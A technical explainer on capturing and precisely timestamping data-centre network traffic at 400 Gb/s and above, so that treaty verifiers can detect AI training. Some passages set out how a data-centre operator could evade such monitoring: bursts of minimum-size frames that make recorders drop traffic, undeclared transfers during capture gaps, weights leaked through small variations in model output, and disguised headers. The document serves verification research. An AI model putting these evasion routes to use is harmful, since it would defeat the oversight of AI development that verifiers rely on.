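# Lossless traffic capture and precise timestamping at 400 Gb/s and above for verifying AI training limits

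## What does it mean to capture all the traffic on a link, and why would a treaty need it?

An international agreement on AI might cap the computation used to train a model, or halt the training of models that seem too dangerous. States that sign one will want verification, a way for each to judge whether the others comply. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares the situation without verification to a prisoner's dilemma, in which states fail to reach a deal that would benefit them all. As a precedent, it cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which new ways of verifying missiles helped make possible.

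In terms borrowed from computer security, the prover operates the data centre and must show compliance, and the verifier checks it. A prover can be a company, or a state that answers for the companies on its territory, and under an agreement between rivals each state may well be both prover and verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's work into checking that declared uses of large-scale computing are what the prover claims, and that there are no undeclared ones. Undeclared work could take place in a hidden data centre, which inspectors and intelligence agencies would have to find, or in a known one. For example, a prover might declare that ten thousand accelerators (the specialised chips, mostly GPUs, that do the computing for AI) are answering customers' questions while a large share of them train a forbidden model.

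Network taps address this second case. A tap copies the signal on a link without changing the traffic. On optical fibre it can be a splitter with no electronics, which lets most of the light through and diverts a tenth or a twentieth of it down a second fibre, the monitor leg, to a capture device. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya from April 2026, describes a verification procedure that uses taps. The prover first declares what code, data and models run on the hardware. The verifier's taps copy the traffic on the links to capture devices, which timestamp it and record the headers and fingerprints of the contents in a signed log. The prover keeps the contents. Later the verifier compares the log with the declarations, and can challenge the prover to produce the data behind any entry.

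The log has to capture everything because it must support the claim that nothing else ran on these machines, and missing traffic weakens that claim. Rare, random gaps may do little harm, but the prover could send undeclared traffic during any gaps it can predict or cause.

### Traffic at the edge and traffic inside

Network engineers call the traffic between a data centre and the outside world north-south. It consists of customers' requests, the answers to them, and administrative traffic. East-west traffic stays inside the data centre, where accelerators exchange partial results and servers read from storage.

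Far more traffic moves inside a data center than leaves it. Cankaya scales up throughput figures from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to estimate that a unit of 256 GPUs serving a chat model produces 385,000 output tokens (roughly, word fragments) a second. With formatting, each token takes about 250 bytes to send, so the unit's output leaves the building at 0.77 Gb/s. A site with 200,000 GPUs has just under 800 such units and would therefore send about 600 Gb/s in total across its external links. Inside the site, the same unit might devote eight switches with 64 ports each to traffic with other units, which at 400 Gb/s a port gives a capacity of 204.8 Tb/s. This is a loose comparison because it sets installed capacity against estimated traffic. But the unit's internal capacity is more than 250,000 times its external traffic, so its internal traffic would be far larger even if most of those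 links were idle.

Individual links at the edge are also slower than east-west links. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe 100 Gb/s as typical for an edge link. Capture at 400 Gb/s and above is therefore mainly a problem for east-west links.

A verifier may want to tap the traffic inside a site as well as at its edge, because the prover could hide data in the edge traffic. Without such leakage, perfect recording at the edge would be enough in principle, since the prover's instructions must enter there and the results must leave there. Cankaya and colleagues, who propose fingerprinting all the edge traffic, calculate that a site of 200,000 GPUs could hide about 40 Mbit/s in the small unverifiable variations of its models' output, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst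 case, with every GPU busy and the prover in full control of the outputs, and better replay of the computations would reduce the figure. Cankaya and colleagues treat taps on the internal, or east-west, traffic as an added layer of defence.

The inside links are more directly useful for verifying a limit on training. When training spreads over many units, the units must keep sharing gradients, the corrections they compute for the model's weights. They do so through collectives, operations in which many accelerators take part. The data has to cross the links between units, so it is hard to train this way without creating traffic on them.

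Taps on the optical links between units capture only the traffic that crosses those links, so a training run could avoid them by staying inside one unit. Within a rack, accelerators often exchange data over copper, at rates that Baker and colleagues put on the scale of terabytes a second per tap, and tapping those connections would require modifying proprietary hardware. Cankaya points out that a pod of Google's TPU accelerators can exceed 9,000 chips, enough to complete a frontier training run without sending traffic through a tap placed between pods.

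### How fast is line rate?

*Network Traffic Hashing*, a July 2026 notebook from the engineering firm Amodo Design, says that links between racks in frontier AI data centres now run at 100, 200, 400 and 800 Gb/s, with 1.6 Tb/s arriving during the year. The 1.6 Tb/s hardware is arriving before the formal standard is finished. IEEE (2026), which maintains the Ethernet standard, announced that the first ballot on P802.3dj, the amendment covering 1.6 Tb/s, had passed in March, with 487 comments to consider. In mid-August, D'Ambrosia (2026) reported the results of a further round of voting to an IEEE mailing list.

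Ethernet carries data in frames, each with headers, a payload and a checksum. Line rate is the highest rate at which a link can carry them, and in frames per second it depends on their size. The smallest frame has 64 bytes. A fixed preamble before it and a compulsory gap after it take up another 20, so it occupies 84 bytes, or 672 bits, on the wire. Divide 400 billion bits a second by 672 and the result is about 595 million frames a second, one every 1.68 nanoseconds. The same arithmetic gives the figures for faster links:

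| Link speed | Minimum frames per second, one direction | Time per frame | Data per second, one direction | Data per second, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 595 million | 1.68 ns | 50 GB | 100 GB |
| 800 Gb/s | 1.19 billion | 0.84 ns | 100 GB | 200 GB |
| 1.6 Tb/s | 2.38 billion | 0.42 ns | 200 GB | 400 GB |

The last column is easy to overlook. Links in data centres are full-duplex, meaning both ends can send at full speed at once. A splitter copies light travelling one way, so a tap on an ordinary two-way link has two monitor legs, each needing its own receiver. A link labelled "400G" can therefore produce up to 800 Gb/s to capture. Capture card labels need the same care. A card with two 200 Gb/s ports can cover both directions of a 200G link, but it cannot cover even one direction of a 400G link.

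AI data centres make heavy use of jumbo frames, with payloads of up to about 9,000 bytes, because they move bulk data more efficiently. At that size a 400 Gb/s link carries only about 5.5 million frames a second, one every 181 nanoseconds, so a recorder has about a hundred times longer to handle each frame than it does with minimum-size frames. Lossless capture still has to mean capture at line rate for every frame size, even if honest training traffic never comes near the worst case, because the prover decides what goes over the link. If a recorder keeps up with large frames but fails on small ones, a prover with something to hide can send a burst of tiny frames at the right moment.

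### Four records of a link

"Capturing the traffic" can mean keeping quite different things.

The simplest record is a byte count, such as the amount of data that crossed the link each second. It takes almost no storage, and at the edge of a site it could expose a large unexplained transfer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests joint monitoring of traffic in and out of data centres to reduce the risk of someone improperly moving model weights. Inside the site, traffic volume gives some indication of the kind of work being done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Those classifiers used power consumption, memory bandwidth and the utilisation of accelerator cores as well as network bandwidth, so the result does not show what byte counts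 could do alone. Accuracy also fell when training was spread across several providers. A byte count can show that a link was busy, and perhaps too busy for the declared workload, but it cannot establish what the data was for.

A second option is to keep only the headers of every frame, with its arrival time. Headers give the source, the destination and usually the length, so the verifier can reconstruct how much each machine sent to each other machine, and when. Training repeats the same computation thousands of times, so a regular pattern of exchanges among a fixed group of accelerators would be evidence of training, even without reading the payload. That evidence is circumstantial. The prover's own machines write the headers and could disguise addresses, though relabelling alone would not hide the volume and timing of the exchanges. Storing 64 bytes per frame for headers and timestamp would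 take about 0.35 GB a second with jumbo frames at 400 Gb/s, under 1% of the traffic. With minimum-size frames, the record would be nearly as large as the traffic itself.

Digests of the contents let the verifier check whether data the prover later hands over really crossed the link at the stated time. A digest is the fixed-size output of a hash function. The same data always gives the same digest, and with a good cryptographic function nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same one. The digest alone reveals nothing useful about the data. It must be long enough to make accidental matches unlikely at the link's frame rate. Amodo Design uses the standard approximation that the first accidental match among *N* possible digests comes after about √(π*N*/2) of them. With minimum-size frames at 400 Gb/s, that takes about nine seconds for 64-bit digests and roughly 1,200 years for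 128-bit digests, which take up 16 bytes per frame.

Digests are awkward to use inside an AI cluster because changing one bit of the data produces a completely different digest. The prover must therefore either have kept the data or be able to regenerate it exactly. Cankaya considers it feasible to retain all north-south traffic but infeasible to store all east-west traffic. Large computations are slightly non-deterministic, so regenerated east-west traffic can differ from the original in its last digits, and it would then fail the test just as forged data would.

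Full contents would be the strongest record, because the verifier's side could rerun part of the computation and compare the results directly. They would also contain the gradients, activations and data that the prover most wants to protect, so the analysis would have to happen somewhere both sides can secure. The volume is also a problem, because a 400 Gb/s link running at full rate in both directions fills a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds and produces more than eight petabytes a day. Baker and colleagues, who also allow for faster connections, estimate that each tap would fill a drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, and conclude that verifiers would need substantial random sampling, real-time processing or both.

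The four kinds of record differ far more in what they store than in the work they require from the receiver. Ordinary counters can supply a byte count, but a complete record of any other kind requires the device to receive every frame, find where it begins and ends, and process it before the next one arrives. Keeping only headers therefore reduces the storage needed but does little to reduce the receiver's work.

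### Timestamps and loss

The word "precision" is often used for two different properties of a timestamp. Resolution is the smallest time difference the timestamp can express. Accuracy is how far it may be from the true time on a common reference. A stopwatch that shows hundredths of a second has good resolution, but its reading will still be wrong if someone started it late. Cankaya lists a commercial 100 Gb/s tap with a "timestamp precision" of 100 picoseconds. Such a figure describes resolution, and accuracy can't be inferred from it.

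Which timestamp property matters depends on what the verifier is comparing. For the intervals between frames on one link, a constant clock error cancels out, and resolution is the first thing to check. At 400 Gb/s, timestamps in steps of 10 nanoseconds would give several minimum-size frames in a row the same time. If the verifier is comparing two taps whose clocks disagree by one microsecond, it cannot tell which of two events came first when they are less than a microsecond apart. A 400 Gb/s link can carry 595 minimum-size frames in that time.

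Loss also has two meanings. On the live network, a switch may discard a frame because its buffer is full. The sender normally transmits the data again, and a tap along the way records everything that passes it, including repeats, so its record is still complete. When the capture device loses a frame, the frame has crossed the link and reached its destination but is missing from the record. A passive tap cannot request that it be sent again.

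Amodo Design lost frames this way in its own tests when it assigned more than 32 threads to receiving and hashing small frames on a server with 32 physical processor cores. The threads began to share cores, their queues overflowed, and frames were lost before the server could hash them, while the traffic generator kept sending. On a tapped production link, such a loss would likewise not have affected the prover's machines or shown up in the network's own error counters. "Lossless capture" means that no frames are lost on the monitoring side, and this has to include the optics. If the light on the monitor leg is too weak for the receiver to read a frame correctly, that frame is missing from the record too.

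## What does training traffic look like on a single link?

Training repeats a round of computation called a step. In the forward pass, the accelerators run a batch of examples through the model and measure the error in its outputs. In the backward pass they compute the gradients, and then they update the weights. Accelerators that share the work have to combine their results before they can go on, so the network carries a lot of data in a short time and then less while the chips compute. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes GPUs in Meta's clusters combining results several times in every step, each time moving large volumes of data within milliseconds.

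### How operators divide the work

What the bursts contain depends on how the operator has split up the model and its training data.

Under data parallelism, several copies of the model train on different examples. Each copy computes its own gradients, then an all-reduce, a collective operation across all the copies, adds up the gradients and gives every copy the sum. If the weights are too large for each copy to hold in full, the operator can split them across the copies and replace the all-reduce with two other collectives. An all-gather collects a layer's weights when that layer is computed, and a reduce-scatter adds up the gradients but gives each copy only its own share of the sum.

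Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across accelerators. The accelerators have to combine their partial results in every layer, typically with all-reduces, so operators usually keep this traffic inside one server, where connections are much faster. Traffic kept inside a server is invisible to the network's switches, as Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMPrism* when trying to diagnose slow training jobs from network records alone.

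Pipeline parallelism assigns consecutive layers to each group of accelerators, called a stage. Each transfer is between two neighbouring stages, with activations (intermediate results) passing forward and gradients passing back, and involves no collective operation. The transfers are small and frequent because operators split each batch into micro-batches to keep all the stages busy.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks called experts. Different accelerators hold different experts, so in each mixture-of-experts layer they send tokens to the right experts and then send the results back. Both transfers are all-to-alls, collectives in which every participant sends different data to every other. The amount of this traffic that crosses between servers varies. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) lists data parallelism, pipeline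 parallelism and two methods of splitting up long inputs among the main users of the data-centre network, but not tensor or expert parallelism. However, a group of experts too large for the fast connections inside a server or rack has to use the network too.

Large training runs combine these methods. Suppose a model has 64 billion parameters. The operator divides its layers among 16 servers, splits each layer across the eight GPUs of a server, and trains 64 copies at once, which takes 8,192 GPUs. Each GPU is responsible for 500 million parameters, and at two bytes each, their gradients take up 1 GB. Once per step, the GPU must sum its gradients with those of its 63 counterparts, all in other servers. A group of 64 is realistic even for a much larger run. Gangidi and colleagues report that combining several kinds of parallelism keeps the largest collective to hundreds of GPUs in jobs that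 use tens of thousands.

### A ring all-reduce, step by step

In a ring all-reduce, *N* participants add up their gradients by forming a circle in which each sends only to the next. This avoids sending everything to one machine, whose link would hold up all the others. Each participant cuts its *S* bytes of data into *N* equal segments.

Each participant starts by sending a different segment to its neighbour. The neighbour adds its own version of that segment and passes the sum on. After *N* − 1 of these sends, each participant holds one segment that includes everyone's contribution. The finished segments then travel round the circle in the same way, but participants copy them instead of adding to them. After another *N* − 1 sends, everyone has the complete result.

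Each participant has made 2(*N* − 1) sends of *S*/*N* bytes:

bytes sent = 2(*N* − 1)/*N* × *S*

With four participants, each one sends a quarter of the data six times, or 1.5*S* in total. With more participants the total approaches 2*S*, so adding machines hardly increases the load on each link. NVIDIA's Collective Communication Library (NCCL), which runs these operations on its GPUs, follows the same sequence. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) traced it through the code in *Demystifying NCCL* and counted 2*N* − 1 steps for each GPU. In the last step, the GPU receives data but sends none.

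With *N* = 64, *S* = 1 GB and a 400 Gb/s link (50 GB a second), each segment is 15.6 MB. Each GPU makes 126 sends totalling 1.97 GB, which takes about 39 milliseconds at full speed. A single send, or ring step, takes about 313 microseconds. The GPU receives from its other neighbour at the same time, so both monitor legs of a tap on its link would be full.

Many AI clusters carry this data with RoCEv2, a protocol for direct memory-to-memory transfers over Ethernet. A RoCEv2 frame holds at most 4,096 bytes of payload, even on a network that allows jumbo frames. Headers, checksums, the preamble and the gap between frames bring the total to about 4,180 bytes, so a new frame starts every 84 nanoseconds. A ring step takes about 3,800 frames and the whole burst about 480,000.

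| Timescale | What happens | Length in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Training step | Forward pass, backward pass and update | Usually seconds for a large language model |
| Burst | One all-reduce of 1 GB among 64 GPUs | 39 ms |
| Ring step | Each GPU sends one 15.6 MB segment | 313 µs |
| Frame | One payload of 4,096 bytes | 84 ns |

The 39 milliseconds cover only the payload, and frame overhead brings the burst to about 40. Real links come close to this. In *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured 191 Gb/s on a 200 Gb/s link at ByteDance with the same maximum payload. At that efficiency, the example burst would last 41 milliseconds.

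The layout of the job matters more. In the example, each of 64 servers holds one member of the group. If the 64 GPUs filled eight servers instead, most hops in the ring would stay inside a server, and the library could divide the remaining traffic among eight network cards. Each link would then carry an eighth of the data, in a burst of about 5 milliseconds.

### How software blurs the ring

NCCL sends a 15.6 MB segment in smaller pieces. It divides the data among several parallel channels, each with a 4 MiB buffer that is normally cut into eight slots of 512 KiB. These sizes come from Hu and colleagues' study of version 2.19.1 and apply to the protocol NCCL uses for large transfers. If a channel's share of the data does not fit in its buffer, NCCL runs the whole ring sequence on one portion and then starts again on the next. The 126 long sends of the textbook version therefore become thousands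 of short ones. A full slot takes about 10 microseconds to cross a 400 Gb/s link, so the regular structure between burst and frame may appear at a timescale closer to 10 microseconds than to 313. This fits production figures from Gangidi and colleagues, who report that Meta's network cards handle 512 KB messages in an all-reduce.

Frames from different channels also alternate on the link, and each channel can be at a different point in its own ring. Some of the messages are very short. For every pair of GPUs, NCCL sets up one connection for the bulk data and another, in the opposite direction, for a small notice that the receiver is ready. The sender follows its data with a completion signal, which can be a write with no data in it. A verifier who keeps headers could use these short messages to find where transfers begin and end, even with several channels mixed together, which a verifier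 with only byte counts could not do.

For smaller amounts of data, NCCL often replaces the ring with a tree. Participants send their data up to a root, adding it together on the way, and the root sends the result back down. NCCL builds two trees to use the links evenly, and a machine in the middle of one is normally at the edge of the other. If each tree handles half the data, a participant with two children in one tree and none in the other sends 2*S* in total, almost exactly what the ring would require. The two algorithms are therefore hard to tell apart by volume, but the tree lacks the ring's sequence of 126 equal steps. In tests on 16 nodes, Hu and colleagues found that the ring was faster for large messages and the tree for small ones. Some networks can also do the addition in their switches, which reduces the data GPUs have to send.

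Operators also try to overlap communication with computation so that GPUs don't sit idle waiting for the network. The backward pass starts at the model's last layer, so training software can send that layer's gradients while the GPUs are still computing those of earlier layers. This splits one long burst into a series of shorter ones. Sharded data parallelism has a similar effect because the two halves of a ring all-reduce, a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather, can occur at different points in the step. In the example, each half would last about 20 milliseconds. Training methods designed to communicate rarely would instead lengthen the quiet periods.

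The traffic a tap captures also depends on where the tap is. The worked example describes the link between a GPU's network card and its first switch. In the clusters that Gangidi and colleagues describe, that link is a copper cable, and the fibre starts one level higher, between the rack's switch and the rest of the cluster. A splitter on that fibre would copy traffic from several GPUs. Meta at first assigned each flow (the frames that share one pair of addresses and ports) to a path by hashing those addresses and ports, so a given fibre might carry two large flows at once or none.

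Ultra Ethernet, a successor to RoCEv2, sprays the packets of one transfer over many paths, according to DYNANIC (2026), which sells FPGA-based network equipment. A tap on any one path would catch only a fraction of each ring step. Packet headers may also change. In August, Meta (2026) released the specification of MetaRoCE, its own transport protocol for AI traffic on ordinary Ethernet, so a verifier cannot count on finding standard RoCEv2 frames.

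### Measurements from clusters

Despite this blurring, large-model training has been easy to identify in practice, at least when nobody was trying to hide it. Jiang and colleagues tested LLMPrism on a large commercial platform where the provider cannot see what its tenants' jobs are doing. Switches there mirror parts of the packets to a server, producing a record of each flow's start time, duration, size, source and destination. LLMPrism used one minute of these records to sort 2,880 GPUs into 19 training jobs, and the tenants confirmed the result. The method relies on GPUs in one job exchanging traffic only with each other.

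The software then looks for training steps, using the fact that gaps between flows are much shorter within a step than between steps, and that every step ends with a stretch of data-parallel traffic. Pairs of GPUs that exchange pipeline traffic send flows of a single size, while data-parallel pairs send several sizes. In five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, the software used these rules to tell the two kinds of pair apart in 96% of cases after one minute, and in all cases after checking the pairs against one another. For one job of the same size, Jiang and colleagues compared the reconstructed timeline with the training software's own logs and found an error of at most 0.3%.

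This is the best evidence that step, group and type of parallelism are all visible from outside a job. But it comes from a platform devoted to training, where LLMPrism never had to distinguish training from other traffic and tenants had no reason to disguise what they sent.

The peak rates reported from production are as high as the links allow. Gangidi and colleagues write that flows switch on and off over milliseconds and can reach the full speed of the network card during a burst. *Alibaba HPN*, @Scale's summary of Alibaba's training network, contrasts a small number of periodic bursts, at rates such as 400 Gb/s, with the millions of flows below 10 Gb/s found in general cloud computing. Hourly averages are much lower, though they do not rule out bursts at full speed. Jiang and colleagues found that data-parallel flows typically averaged 100 to 180 Gb/s at each switch over an hour, and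 30 to 60 Gb/s at switches with a fault.

Meta's training jobs also used few connections per GPU. In production jobs with 128 GPUs, each GPU used an average of four queue pairs (the endpoints of an RDMA connection) for all-reduce and 15 for all-to-all. Meta's broader statistics cover about 30,000 jobs from late 2023. They exclude its language models, which were too large for the sample, but Gangidi and colleagues argue that the results also apply to them because the collectives in large jobs are of similar size.

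*On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues, 2024) describes a small laboratory experiment that trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million parameters, over a single 100 Gb/s switch. Long quiet periods alternated with runs of bursts. The number of bursts in each run corresponded to the number of convolution layers in the model, and their sizes corresponded to the number of parameters in those layers. Traffic like this could reveal something about a model's architecture as well as showing that training is taking place. In the most uneven case, the busiest 5 milliseconds carried 60 times the average rate, so the average on the 100 Gb/s link was below 1.7 Gb/s. This ratio should not be applied to a frontier cluster, because modern GPUs finish their computation sooner and train far larger models.

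Not every training link falls silent between bursts. *HyGra* (2026), which simulates training networks, describes long-lived flows between pipeline stages and traffic that stays at a steady level once the pipeline is full. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) also reports many large flows of equal size, with data-parallel flows that reach gigabytes and recur at fixed intervals. Flow rates in its simulations held so steady for stretches that skipping those stretches changed the average completion time by only 1%. A link that carries pipeline traffic may therefore look busy and flat for much of a step. The traffic still repeats, but a detector that looks only for silence followed by a burst could miss the repetition.

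Some training does not use these collectives. Huang and colleagues describe ByteDance systems that train recommendation models. Hundreds of trainers fetch parameters from dedicated servers and send updates back. Messages in one workload averaged 20 KB, and many machines sent to the same server at once. A detector built around large, regular all-reduces would not recognise this as training, though detecting it may matter little for an agreement on frontier models.

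### Inference can fill a link too

Serving a large model also takes more than one server, and some of the resulting traffic resembles training traffic. Often, one group of servers processes prompts and another generates the answers. Cankaya notes that DeepSeek spread each prompt-processing unit over four servers and each answer-generating unit over 18.

The key-value cache, the intermediate results that the model stores for every token of the prompt, travels between the two kinds of unit. In a model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer, a 10,000-token prompt produces 3.3 GB of cache, which would occupy a 400 Gb/s link for 66 milliseconds. That is longer than the all-reduce in the worked example. A verifier who measured only volume and peak rate could easily mistake one for the other.

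The timing of these transfers differs because it depends on customers. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that requests to most models arrive unevenly, and that busy and quiet periods tend to persist. These findings describe requests, and batching and queues will change the pattern before it reaches a link. Cache transfers should also vary in size because prompts vary in length, whereas a training run sends the same amount of gradient data in every step.

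Expert-parallel serving is harder to separate from training on timing alone, because it also has a regular rhythm. To generate one token for each customer in a batch, the model runs through all its layers, with an all-to-all before and after the experts in each. If a GPU sends each of 128 tokens to eight experts on other servers, at 7,168 bytes per copy, it sends 7.3 MB, which takes about 147 microseconds at 400 Gb/s. The GPU repeats this for every layer with experts, then starts again for the next token. Cankaya puts the typical time per token at 10 to 100 milliseconds. A link in such a cluster would therefore show short, dense bursts that repeat many times a second among a fixed group of GPUs.

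The data-parallel exchange is therefore a more distinctive sign of training than a regular beat, which is not enough on its own. Copies of a model that train together must keep exchanging gradients, but copies that serve customers have no gradients to add up and can work independently. Summing gigabytes of data across the same GPUs at the end of every step, for days or weeks, has no obvious purpose in ordinary inference.

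## How precisely must frames be timed to recognise training?

Training repeats on several timescales, from steps that last seconds to frames that last nanoseconds. A timing error matters when it is large compared with the timescale the verifier relies on. Clocks good to a few milliseconds are probably enough to recognise a large training run that nobody is hiding. To follow the stages of a single all-reduce, the verifier needs precision of tens of microseconds. Nanosecond precision matters only for a few tasks that involve individual frames.

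### How random error blurs a rhythm

The usual tool for finding a rhythm in a list of timestamps is the Fourier transform, which tests one frequency at a time. Each event can be drawn as an arrow on a dial that turns once per cycle. If events recur at the frequency being tested, the arrows all point the same way and add up; otherwise they mostly cancel.

A random error in a timestamp turns its arrow slightly to one side. Suppose the errors are independent of one another and follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. On average, the component at frequency *f* then shrinks by the factor

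exp(−2π²*f*²σ²)

How much a timing error weakens a periodic signal depends only on the size of the error relative to the period. An error of 7% of the period leaves about 90% of the signal's amplitude, and an error of 19% leaves half.

The 313-microsecond ring step from the worked example has a frequency of about 3,200 Hz. The table compares it with the 10-microsecond pieces in which NCCL sends its data and with a 667-millisecond training step, which *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) reports for a test run of DeepSeek-V3 on 16 nodes. The percentages come from the formula.

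| Random error (σ) | Amplitude left, 10 µs piece | Amplitude left, 313 µs ring step | Amplitude left, 667 ms training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ns | 99.8% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 µs | 82% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10 µs | almost nothing | 98% | almost 100% |
| 100 µs | nothing | 13% | almost 100% |
| 1 ms | nothing | almost nothing | almost 100% |
| 100 ms | nothing | nothing | 64% |

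A weakened rhythm can still be detected if the record is long enough. Random scatter among *N* independent events produces a background of roughly 1/√*N*. For the 480,000 frames in the example burst, that is about 0.14%, so a strong rhythm reduced to 13% of its strength would still be detectable. With 1 millisecond of timing error, the ring-step rhythm is reduced to less than 10⁻⁸⁷ of its strength, which is too weak to detect with any amount of data.

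These percentages are relative to the strength of the traffic's original rhythm. If a GPU sends segments with almost no pause between them, the ring-step rhythm is faint even with perfect clocks. Short pauses and sharp edges also disappear sooner than the basic rhythm because they depend on its higher harmonics, and the loss grows with the square of the frequency.

### Volume and the training step

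The coarsest test is whether a link carries more data than the declared work would explain. Each GPU in the worked example sends 1.97 GB per training step. Khashab and colleagues report a step time of 2.95 seconds for another model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, on 64 nodes. At that pace, each GPU's link would average 5.3 Gb/s. A link that carries the 3.3 GB cache of a 10,000-token prompt once a minute averages 0.44 Gb/s.

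A verifier could tell these two links apart by counting bytes over a minute. A clock error of one second would move at most one of the roughly 20 bursts across either end of the window. The test fails when the inference load is heavier, because one such prompt every five seconds produces about as much traffic as the training run.

Coarse traffic counts also hide a lot of detail. *SAKURAONE* (2026), which describes a cluster for developing language models, notes that its 60-second readings smooth out bursts shorter than a second and may understate peak demand. The cluster's switch counters also could not separate traffic by job, and in one case a six-node job in the same part of the cluster inflated the figures for the job under study.

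GPU readings taken once a second can be enough to recognise training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings such as power draw and temperature to separate training from other work with 98% accuracy in five-second windows. Because they used no network traffic, their result is limited evidence of how precisely a tap must time frames, but it suggests that training is distinctive at this timescale.

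*SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) sampled the throughput of every network card once a second in a training cloud with more than 40,000 GPUs to work out which GPUs exchange data. The system needs this information to look for network faults efficiently, and it cannot see the customers' software. It uses a short-time Fourier transform to extract the rhythm of each card's traffic. Cards in the same position in different copies of a model burst in the same pattern, so the system groups cards with similar rhythms. It favours groups of equal size and never puts two cards from one server in the same group. It orders pipeline stages by which bursts earlier.

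One-second sampling blurred the bursts. Recorded peaks reached only about 15 Gb/s, although Liu and colleagues say the true peaks were close to line rate. Their cards ran at 200 or 400 Gb/s, so a card would have sent 15 gigabits in 38 to 75 milliseconds and been idle for the rest of the second. The samples still showed the rhythm of training because a step on this platform typically lasts about 30 seconds. SkeletonHunter's published precision of 98.2% and recall of 99.3% measure how well it finds network faults, not how often it infers the parallelism correctly. Liu and colleagues note that the inference can fail when customers are debugging or use unfamiliar kinds of parallelism.

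One-second samples can only show rhythms with periods longer than two seconds. They would capture the 2.95-second step, but the 667-millisecond step would at best appear as a false rhythm with a period of about two seconds. By the 7% rule, the timing error must be below about 50 milliseconds to find the shorter step.

Flow records can give finer timing. LLMPrism estimates at each flow the probability that the pattern of gaps has just changed, and marks a new step when that probability exceeds 95%. The 0.3% error in its reconstructed timeline would be 30 milliseconds in a ten-second step, or 2 milliseconds in a 667-millisecond one. Jiang and colleagues do not say how precise the underlying timestamps were, so their result does not establish how precise a clock must be.

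Before cross-checking, LLMPrism's accuracy in classifying GPU pairs rose from 96% with one minute of records to 99.6% with ten minutes.

A verifier who can divide the traffic into steps can also check how much data each step contains. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* that the traffic of a dense GPT model (one without experts) can be calculated in advance from its architecture and parallelism settings. Their predictions matched measurements on models with 39 to 145 billion parameters. The verifier could therefore compare the bytes in each step with what the declared model should produce. This would require only enough timing precision to find the boundaries between steps.

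Millisecond precision would also reveal some structure inside the step. Li and colleagues recorded one GPU's traffic while training the 145-billion-parameter model and found that it alternated regularly between sending and computing. A step with *m* micro-batches had 2*m* blocks of communication, half in the forward pass and half in the backward pass. If a 2.95-second step had 16 micro-batches, its 32 blocks would be at most 92 milliseconds apart on average, and a random timing error of up to about 7 milliseconds would preserve 90% of the rhythm's strength. However, tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99% of the traffic volume they measured. Operators usually keep that traffic inside a server, so a network tap might capture a much weaker pattern.

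The length of a training step can vary by far more than a clock error of a few milliseconds. In NVIDIA's tests on conventional Ethernet, a DeepSeek-V3 run averaged 735 milliseconds per step alone on the network and 1.18 seconds when other traffic competed with it. More precise timestamps would not remove this variation, so a detector has to track it.

### Collectives and their order across links

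Expert-parallel inference also produces a regular beat, so finding one does not establish that a cluster is training. A verifier might therefore try to recognise the collectives themselves. *Towards Training Private LLMs* (2026) contrasts tensor-parallel inference, which runs small collectives at every layer, with data-parallel training, which concentrates its communication in the gradient exchange after the backward pass. The distinction is less clear for other collectives. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) points out that inference largely reuses the communication patterns of training's forward pass.

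In mixture-of-experts models, the pattern of traffic between GPUs might reveal the backward pass. Li and colleagues measured four all-to-alls per expert layer in each training step. Two occur in the forward pass, where the second reverses the transfers of the first. Two more follow in the backward pass, with the same amounts of data between the same GPUs, because gradients have to revisit the experts that handled each token. Inference has only the first two, so a verifier who saw the same uneven pattern of transfers repeat later in the step would have evidence of a backward pass. The verifier would need to measure how much data each pair of GPUs exchanged and separate successive all-to-alls. In the earlier inference example, each all-to-all took 147 microseconds, so timing errors of tens of microseconds would be acceptable. Li and colleagues demonstrated the pattern in a model with only 1.3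 billion parameters, and they were not trying to tell training from inference.

Traffic also has visible structure at even shorter intervals. Khashab and colleagues write that tightly coupled collectives consist of dependent messages that each take on the order of 10 microseconds to send. NVIDIA's switches can record a histogram of bandwidth measured every microsecond. When one GPU is slow, the healthy ones alternate between sending at full speed and sending nothing while they wait for it. NVIDIA uses this pattern to find faulty machines, but its paper does not test whether the same histograms could identify training.

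Measurements of GPU current suggest that a verifier may not need much finer timing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) sampled the current 10 million times a second and found that the signal from AI workloads lay mostly below about 20 kHz. One cycle at 20 kHz lasts 50 microseconds. Current and network traffic are different signals, so this supports the estimate only indirectly.

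All these tests can work on a single link, where a constant clock error cancels out. The error shifts the traffic's rhythm in time but doesn't change the frequency or strength that the Fourier transform measures.

When the verifier compares two links, however, the clocks at their taps have to agree, ideally to within tens of microseconds for this task. Suppose GPU A sends a segment to GPU B, which adds its own data and starts sending the result 313 microseconds later. If the clock at B's tap is 400 microseconds behind the clock at A's, the log will show B sending the result 87 microseconds before A sent the original segment. Recording more ring steps averages out random errors but does not remove this constant offset.

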